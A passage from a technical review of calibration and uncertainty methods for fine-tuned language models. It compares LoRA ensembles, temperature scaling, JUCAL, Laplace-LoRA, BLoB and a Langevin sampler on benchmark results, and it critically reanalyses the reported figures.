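where g is the gradient after rescaling by the optimiser, γ is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. The usual λ is 0.01, which has almost no effect at the step size they used. They raised it to between 100 and 1,000, so that every step also shrank B by 0.5% to 5%. The rescaled gradient is rarely much larger than 1, so the entries of B can hardly grow beyond about 1/λ. Since the adapter's correction is the product BA, this keeps the model close to its pretrained version and limits how far the logits can grow.

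Strong decay usually lowered accuracy somewhat, but decay and averaging together gave the best NLL. Applying the decay only to A left NLL high, while applying it to both matrices greatly reduced accuracy. Stopping training early or penalising departures from the pretrained model's predictions also improved calibration, but when applied strongly, these measures made the ensemble members so similar that averaging them no longer helped.

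On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not distinguish the LoRA ensemble from a much worse ensemble that trained only the last layer. Both had an ECE of 0.06, but the LoRA ensemble had an accuracy of 83% and an NLL of 0.58, compared with 52% and 1.25 for the last-layer ensemble.

Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters for Mistral-7B with a lower learning rate and the penalty on BA described above, choosing the penalty's strength by validation loss. On CommonsenseQA, validation loss began to rise after about three epochs, but it rose much less for the ensemble than for its members. The members had become more confident, but in different answers, so averaging their predictions still removed much of the excess confidence.

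On the MMLU questions, they found no significant difference between the ensemble and a single adapter. They attribute this to the small training sets, which the members overfit before learning anything general. Wang and colleagues had found gains from averaging on the same kind of questions, but with a different model and much larger learning steps, which may have made the members disagree more.

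### Comparison with Laplace-LoRA on SST-2

Mühlematter and colleagues also compared ensembles with Laplace-LoRA, which they call Bayesian LoRA. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 film reviews, with eight members per ensemble. The Brier scores are summed over both labels.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, full fine-tuning | 92.5 | 0.064 | 0.345 | 0.136 |
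| One LoRA adapter | 91.6 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 0.148 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.9 | 0.061 | 0.364 | 0.223 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 90.7 | 0.036 | 0.247 | 0.139 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.2 | 0.047 | 0.234 | 0.112 |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.7 | 0.038 | 0.208 | 0.114 |

The LoRA ensemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score than Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE, but it beat the LoRA ensemble by only 0.002, which is less than the spread between training runs, and the test set has only 872 sentences. The deep ensemble had slightly better accuracy and Brier score than the LoRA ensemble, but a worse NLL.

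Mühlematter and colleagues attribute Laplace-LoRA's lower accuracy to a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. This explanation is doubtful for a task with two labels, because Laplace-LoRA averages over a symmetric range of logit differences, which should almost never change the predicted label. The lower accuracy more likely comes from the adapter they applied the method to. The experiment therefore compares two training setups as well as two ways of estimating uncertainty.

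### Calibrating before or after pooling

Temperature scaling can be combined with an ensemble in two ways. Pool-then-calibrate averages the members' probabilities and then applies one temperature to the result. Calibrate-then-pool applies temperature scaling to each member and then averages the calibrated probabilities.

In the example with two calibrated models, pool-then-calibrate uses a temperature of 0.71, which raises the confidence of 0.80 to 0.875 and leaves the ties at 0.50. ECE falls from 0.06 to zero and NLL from 0.456 to 0.440. Calibrating each model separately changes nothing because both are already calibrated, so the ensemble stays underconfident. According to Heiss and colleagues, Rahaman and Thiery recommended pooling before calibrating.

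A single temperature applied after pooling cannot account for whether the ensemble's members agree. Suppose both members of a two-model ensemble give the chosen option a probability of 0.80 on one question, but give it 0.99 and 0.61 on another. The average is 0.80 in both cases, so any temperature adjusts both averages in the same way.

JUCAL, short for joint uncertainty calibration, uses two constants to treat them differently. With fₘ for the logits of member m and f̄ for the average of all members' logits, it computes

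p = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature shared by all members. The constant c₂ increases the disagreement between members when above 1 and reduces it when below 1. With c₂ = 1, the formula is calibrate-then-pool with one shared temperature. With c₂ = 0, all members become identical.

On the two questions above, setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2 leaves the first at 0.80 and lowers the second to 0.58. Also lowering c₁ to 0.8 gives 0.85 and 0.56. JUCAL can therefore correct an ensemble that is too cautious where its members agree and too confident where they disagree. c₁ mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty and c₂ mainly adjusts epistemic uncertainty, although each affects both.

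Heiss and colleagues choose the two constants by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair with the lowest NLL on validation data. In their experiments, the search took at most 13 minutes on an ordinary processor. The method needs only the members' output probabilities, and it would work equally well on predictions made with draws from a Bayesian posterior.

### JUCAL on six text-classification tasks

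In February 2026, Heiss and colleagues tested the method on stored predictions from language models that another group had fine-tuned, including versions of GPT-2, BERT and T5. The models have between 17 million and 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. For each of six tasks, that group had trained one set of models on all the training data and another on a tenth of it.

To build an ensemble, they repeatedly added the model that most reduced validation NLL, until the ensemble had 5 or 50 members. They then applied either JUCAL or pool-then-calibrate. Besides NLL, they measured the average size of prediction sets. A prediction set lists the most probable labels for a text, with enough labels to include the correct one 99% of the time (99.9% for DBpedia). The table gives the results for models trained on all the data, with pool-then-calibrate labeled "Temperature".

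| Task | Labels | NLL: 5, JUCAL | NLL: 50, temperature | NLL: 50, JUCAL | Set size: 5, JUCAL | Set size: 50, temperature | Set size: 50, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 14 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
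| SetFit, a version of MNLI | 3 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 | 2.24 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
| Tweet, sentiment of tweets | 3 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 2.06 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

With 50 members, JUCAL had 2% to 13% lower NLL than pool-then-calibrate, and its prediction sets were up to 16% smaller. For the models trained on less data, the reduction in NLL ranged from 12% on DBpedia to zero on Tweet and IMDB, and prediction sets were up to 20% smaller.

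Pool-then-calibrate had little effect on most of the 50-member ensembles. On SetFit, for example, it lowered NLL only from 0.5310 to 0.5309. The ensembles' overall confidence was already about right, perhaps because the selection procedure had favoured combinations with a low NLL. The remaining error was in the balance between agreement and disagreement, which a single temperature cannot change.

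Five-member ensembles with JUCAL had a lower NLL than 50-member ensembles with temperature scaling on four of the six tasks, and smaller prediction sets on all six. The difference in NLL is clear only on DBpedia and SetFit. Those two tasks had only 25 candidate models each, so the 50-member ensembles must have included repeats and would need at most 25 model runs per text. For the models trained on less data, the five-member ensembles with JUCAL had a lower NLL on only one task and smaller sets on three. These results therefore do not show that calibration can generally replace a larger ensemble.

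The validation sets were also large, with 5,000 to 112,000 examples. Many fine-tuning projects have only a few hundred validation examples, and fitting two constants to so few is harder than fitting one.

### A reversed ranking on ECE

Heiss and colleagues report that calibrate-then-pool came second overall, after JUCAL, on all their other measures but was among the worst methods on ECE. This ranking combines their text and image-classification experiments, and they don't give one for text alone. However, they report that JUCAL's ECE was as good as or better than calibrate-then-pool's in all 24 text experiments, which covered both training-set sizes and both ensemble sizes.

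They explain the reversal only by noting that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The effect of averaging suggests a more specific reason. Calibrating each member before averaging makes the ensemble underconfident, which raises ECE, but it also stops the most overconfident members from dominating the average, which can improve accuracy and NLL.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose there are again 100 questions with two options. One model has a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, while another has a confidence of 0.99 but is right only 65% of the time. The models agree on 70 questions and get 60 of those right. On the other 30, the first model is right 25 times.

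| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool-then-calibrate | 65 | 0.516 | 0.127 |
| Calibrate-then-pool | 85 | 0.485 | 0.145 |

If the models are pooled before calibration, the ensemble always gives the second model's answer, because its confidence of 0.99 outweighs the first model's 0.85. Applying a temperature afterwards cannot change which answer the ensemble gives. Calibrating first lowers the second model's confidence to 0.65, so the ensemble gives the better model's answer. This ensemble is more accurate and has a lower NLL, but it is underconfident on every question. Pooling first therefore has the lower ECE, even though it gives 20 more wrong answers.

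This explanation assumes that each member has its own fitted temperature. Heiss and colleagues don't say how they fitted the temperature for calibrate-then-pool. If they chose one shared temperature to minimise the NLL of the pooled predictions, that temperature could have offset much of the underconfidence, and the poor ECE would need another explanation. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy would show whether the ensembles were underconfident.

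## Bayesian adapters retested against temperature scaling in 2026

Most published results for Bayesian adapters come from the methods' own developers, who used different base models and training settings. In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues at SRI International released Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a benchmark that runs the main methods in one code base. Four of the five researchers had also developed ScalaBL, one of the methods tested.

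The benchmark compares nine methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with weight decay, temperature scaling of the ordinary adapter, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization. The base models are Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL, which also accepts images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Every adapter in the main experiments had rank 8, and training normally lasted 5,000 steps of four examples each. Methods that average several predictions averaged ten, and each result is the mean of four training runs with different seeds. The researchers copied each method's settings from its original code and did not retune them.

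### Datasets with little left to learn

Samplawski and colleagues mainly criticize the usual tests for having little headroom, meaning that fine-tuning barely improves the model's accuracy. The table shows this for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
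| WinoGrande-small | Fill a gap with one of two nouns | 51.1 | 76.0 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | Work out the output of a logic circuit | 38.7 | 84.2 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SLAKE | Yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 78.9 | 89.2 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | Pick the formula that produced a curve | 67.3 | 96.6 | 1.918 | 0.092 |
| MathVerse | Maths problems with diagrams | 50.2 | 51.3 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

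The gain on ARC-Challenge is seven questions out of 1,172. Even that is uncertain, because a more detailed table in the same paper gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy as 91.2%, the same as before fine-tuning. The researchers found equally little room for improvement on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ.

A Bayesian adapter represents uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. If the model learned almost nothing, the method can only adjust the confidence of answers the model could already give. Samplawski and colleagues call this "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process". The criticism may apply less to the first papers on Bayesian adapters, which used older models such as Llama-2-7B that probably had more to learn from the fine-tuning datasets.

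The gain on Circuit Logic looks larger than it is because the starting accuracy, 38.7%, is worse than guessing between the task's two possible answers. In another of the benchmark's tests, several models scored exactly 61.3% on the same circuits in all four runs, apparently by giving one answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would score 38.7%. Compared with always giving the more common answer, fine-tuning improved accuracy by 23 percentage points, half the apparent gain.

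More room for improvement did not by itself make Bayesian methods useful. Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA each have 10,000 training examples, and ordinary fine-tuning was already well calibrated on both, with an ECE of 2.7% and 1.6%, respectively. It also had a lower NLL than BLoB and ScalaBL on both tasks. On Circuit Logic, the NLL was 0.294 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.311 for BLoB and 0.356 for ScalaBL. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the values were 0.092, 0.102 and 0.141, respectively.

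### Results on the standard questions

On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB and better than Training-Free Bayesianization. ECE is in percent, and "Training-free" means Training-Free Bayesianization.

| Qwen3 size | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature | ECE, BLoB | ECE, training-free | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature | NLL, BLoB | NLL, training-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
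| 0.6B | 20.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 1.213 | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.909 |
| 1.7B | 10.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.637 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| 4B | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.613 | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.429 |
| 8B | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| 14B | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.281 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.188 |

With only 500 test questions, the differences in ECE between temperature scaling and BLoB are not meaningful. Their Brier scores differ by at most 0.004, except for the smallest model, where BLoB's is 0.016 lower.

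The results on the two sets of ARC questions are slightly more favourable to BLoB. Across the 15 combinations of dataset and model size for ARC and OpenBookQA, BLoB had a lower Brier score than temperature scaling in 14 and a lower NLL in ten, with one tie. This is partly because BLoB was usually a little more accurate on ARC. But in all 15, temperature scaling achieved at least 85% of BLoB's reduction in NLL and had a lower NLL than Training-Free Bayesianization.

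The benchmark's settings may have put Training-Free Bayesianization at a disadvantage. The method's noise can change the NLL on training examples by at most 0.3%. If an overfitted adapter has a training NLL of 0.001, the noise can raise it by at most 0.000003, which leaves the adapter almost as overconfident as before. Shi and colleagues had noted that an overfitted adapter can usually take a larger tolerance, but the benchmark kept 0.3% throughout. The benchmark also applied the method to ordinary adapters, although its best published results came from starting with BLoB's means.

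Laplace-LoRA was erratic. With Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, it had an accuracy of 87.9% and an ECE of 42.9%. Since its error rate was only 12.1%, most of this ECE must come from underconfidence. Its NLL of 0.853 was slightly worse than that of the ordinary adapter it was meant to correct.

### Small training sets

WinoGrande comes in several sizes, so the researchers could vary the number of training examples while keeping the test questions the same. The table gives the NLL for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the NLL when every answer is assigned the same confidence, equal to the ordinary adapter's accuracy.

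| Examples | Ordinary | Temperature | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | Training-free | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.722 | 0.803 | 2.060 | 0.596 |
| 640 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 1.867 | 0.551 |
| 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.993 | 0.482 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.356 | 0.390 | 0.361 | 0.407 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when training data are scarce, because they greatly improve on ordinary fine-tuning with the small sets, while all methods give similar results with the largest. But training for 5,000 steps means 125 passes over the smallest set and only two over the largest, so the gap may shrink partly because the larger sets are repeated less. Shorter training on the small sets might have prevented much of the overconfidence.

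The Bayesian methods did best relative to temperature scaling with 2,558 examples. On the two smallest sets, temperature scaling had the lowest NLL of the nine methods, but none of the nine beat the constant baseline.

Temperature scaling might have done even better with a more suitable validation set. WinoGrande has no separate one, so the researchers fitted the temperature on 30,164 questions that appear only in its largest training set. For the models trained on 10,234 examples, this temperature made test NLL worse at all five model sizes, which shouldn't happen with so many validation questions if they resembled the test questions. The validation questions were probably easier, so the fitted temperature left the models too confident on the test. For Qwen3-8B, ECE after temperature scaling was still 13.2% with the smallest training set and 5.8% with the largest.

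The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gives another example of a low ECE with no useful information. Trained on 160 examples, it had its lowest ECE, 2.0%, with BLoB. But its accuracy was 50.2% on two-option questions, and its NLL was 0.694, the same as for a coin flip. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy.

### Unfamiliar questions and noisy scans

Samplawski and colleagues repeated the usual test of unfamiliar questions by training on OpenBookQA and testing on five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU. For Qwen3-8B, the average NLL across subjects was 1.24 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.99 with Training-Free Bayesianization, 0.89 with BLoB, 0.81 with Laplace-LoRA, 0.80 with ScalaBL and 0.77 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling also had the lowest average of all nine methods for the 4B and 14B models. This is surprising because a temperature fitted to familiar questions should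 be too low for unfamiliar ones.

That weakness did appear in a test on logic circuits. Each circuit is equivalent to a written formula, so the researchers could train a model on formulas and test it on circuits. Qwen3-4B scored only 61.3% on the circuits after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling raised its NLL from 0.773 to 0.848, so the temperature fitted to the formulas must have made the model more confident. BLoB's NLL was 0.676 and Training-Free Bayesianization's was 0.650. With Qwen3-8B, BLoB was also more accurate, at 74.0% compared with 64.5% for the ordinary adapter.

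The benchmark's main test of unfamiliar data uses the medical scans in SLAKE. The researchers added random noise to each pixel, in steps up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and ran Qwen3-VL-8B on the result. Accuracy fell for every method. They then measured predictive entropy on the wrong answers:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69) when the model splits its probability evenly between yes and no. At the highest noise level, models fine-tuned with or without weight decay still had low entropy on their errors. BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

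High entropy on wrong answers is desirable only if entropy is lower on right ones. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would get the best possible result on this test.

### Active learning

Bayesian methods showed their clearest advantage in active learning, where a model helps choose which examples people should label next. The researchers started with ten labelled examples from SymbolicRegressionQA and trained an adapter on Qwen3-VL-8B for 1,000 steps. They then scored 1,000 random unlabelled examples, added the ten highest-scoring ones and their labels to the training set, and repeated the process with a new adapter.

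The score was predictive entropy for point estimates and temperature scaling, and Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) for the Bayesian methods. BALD is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual draws. Suppose each question has two answer options. On one question, two draws both give the first option a probability of 0.5. On another, one draw gives it 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so predictive entropy is 0.69 for both questions, but the BALD score is zero for the first and 0.49 for the second. The first question may be ambiguous, but the draws disagree about the second, so a label would help decide between them.

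Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. The order was quite different on the standard questions, where BLoB was among the best. The researchers suspect that ScalaBL overfits less because it has a small number of random values, and that Laplace-LoRA can't estimate curvature well from so few examples.

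A lower NLL doesn't prove that a method chose better examples. Bayesian methods also had a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning on WinoGrande's small training sets, where every method had the same examples. Training all the methods on the examples one method chose would separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the training method.

### Time and memory

On WinoGrande, all the methods that average ten predictions were much slower than a single adapter, and none was significantly faster than the others. They used about the same peak memory as a single adapter because the benchmark computes the predictions one after another.

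Laplace-LoRA was slower than a single adapter, even though it doesn't run the model ten times, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Training was less demanding by comparison, typically taking 5 to 20 minutes per run. Training an ensemble of ten in sequence would therefore take between 50 minutes and a little over three hours.

Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling when the main goal is a well-calibrated classifier. They still consider BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization the most promising Bayesian methods, although their tables support this better for the first two.

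### Validation labels and the order of answers

Temperature scaling needs labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Shi and colleagues argue that this favours Training-Free Bayesianization, which can reuse the training data or even use unlabelled questions by treating the model's own answers as correct. In the benchmark, temperature scaling had 500 extra labelled questions on OpenBookQA and 299 on ARC-Challenge. On WinoGrande it had 30,164, almost 190 times as many as the smallest training set, and anyone with that many labelled questions would train on most of them.

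The results support this reply for BLoB and ScalaBL, which came close to temperature scaling or beat it without using the extra labels. They support it less well for Training-Free Bayesianization, whose NLL on ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B was 0.578, compared with 0.277 for temperature scaling. The benchmark doesn't test how few validation labels temperature scaling needs, which matters most when labels are scarce.

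A Bayesian method could also rank answers by confidence better than temperature scaling, which hardly changes their order, because it can lower confidence more on doubtful questions than on easy ones. AUROC would test this directly, but the benchmark reports only accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score. On OpenBookQA with Qwen3-8B, temperature scaling and BLoB had almost identical values on all four, so there is no sign that BLoB ranked the answers better.

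BLoB's results are more encouraging on the medium WinoGrande set, where its Brier score with Qwen3-8B was 0.259, compared with 0.300 for temperature scaling. A constant confidence equal to each method's accuracy would score 0.287 for BLoB and 0.304 for temperature scaling. BLoB's confidences were clearly more informative than a constant, and the temperature-scaled ones only slightly more so. Some of this difference may come from the unsuitable validation set, and some from BLoB's noisy training rather than from averaging over its posterior. Applying temperature scaling to BLoB's predictions would help separate these causes.

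### A Langevin sampler on the same benchmark

In October 2026, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, compared a new method with all nine from the benchmark, using its code. Langevin Monte Carlo draws weights from a posterior by adding noise to each step of gradient descent:

θ ← θ − h∇L(θ) + √(2h) · noise

Here L is the negative logarithm of the posterior and h is the step size. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the lowest point of L. With small steps and a long enough run, the fraction of time the weights spend in each region roughly matches that region's posterior probability.

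The gradient normally comes from a few examples at a time, and Sahin and colleagues found that its error is occasionally very large. Their method, RA-LMC, computes the gradients of four examples separately. It takes the geometric median of three of them (the point with the smallest total distance to all three), then moves a limited distance from there towards the fourth, so a single extreme gradient has little influence.

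The paper proves that one version of this method converges towards the posterior in a limited sense, but its language model experiments use a different version. That version uses the standard AdamW optimiser, multiplies the noise by 0.000003 on OpenBookQA and 0.0003 on SLAKE, and averages ten adapters from separate training runs. With so little added noise, it probably works more like an ensemble than a posterior sampler.

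The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA and Qwen3-VL-4B on SLAKE, with accuracy and ECE in percent. SG-LMC is Langevin sampling with ordinary averaged gradients.

| Method | OpenBookQA: accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier | SLAKE: accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 7.0 | 0.617 | 0.151 | 89.2 | 10.3 | 1.070 | 0.203 |
| Weight decay | 91.5 | 6.9 | 0.583 | 0.147 | 89.4 | 9.9 | 0.954 | 0.198 |
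| Temperature | 91.4 | 3.1 | 0.293 | 0.138 | 89.2 | 3.6 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3 | 6.6 | 0.545 | 0.151 | 89.4 | 9.8 | 0.832 | 0.197 |
| Ensemble | 91.6 | 5.8 | 0.459 | 0.141 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 0.660 | 0.177 |
| Laplace | 91.9 | 9.3 | 0.317 | 0.158 | 89.4 | 6.6 | 0.283 | 0.172 |
| BLoB | 90.8 | 2.8 | 0.299 | 0.135 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.242 | 0.152 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9 | 3.5 | 0.285 | 0.139 | 89.2 | 3.5 | 0.254 | 0.160 |
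| Training-free | 91.1 | 4.9 | 0.441 | 0.142 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 0.701 | 0.191 |
| SG-LMC | 86.7 | 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.181 | 89.9 | 5.9 | 0.289 | 0.159 |
| RA-LMC | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.264 | 0.125 | 90.6 | 5.1 | 0.254 | 0.151 |

The baseline results closely match the benchmark's own. On OpenBookQA, for example, the NLLs of temperature scaling, BLoB and ScalaBL are all within 0.005 of the original values. Results for the same method had differed far more between earlier papers, so sharing code made the results much easier to reproduce, although it would also reproduce any mistakes in the code.

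Temperature scaling again matched BLoB on OpenBookQA, but BLoB beat it on SLAKE by all three uncertainty measures. The benchmark's own results for the 4B model show the same advantage. With the 8B model, however, temperature scaling had lower ECE and NLL, and the Brier scores were equal.

RA-LMC had the best accuracy and Brier score on both datasets and the best NLL on OpenBookQA. On SLAKE, its Brier score was only 0.001 better than BLoB's, and its ECE was more than twice as high. It answered three more questions correctly than temperature scaling on OpenBookQA and about five more on SLAKE. Its NLL was lower than temperature scaling's by 0.029 on OpenBookQA and 0.024 on SLAKE, but it needs ten training runs, and then ten model runs to answer each question. Sahin and colleagues chose the amount of noise and the limit on the fourth gradient using the validation sets, so RA-LMC, as they ran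 it, needs labelled validation data, as temperature scaling does.
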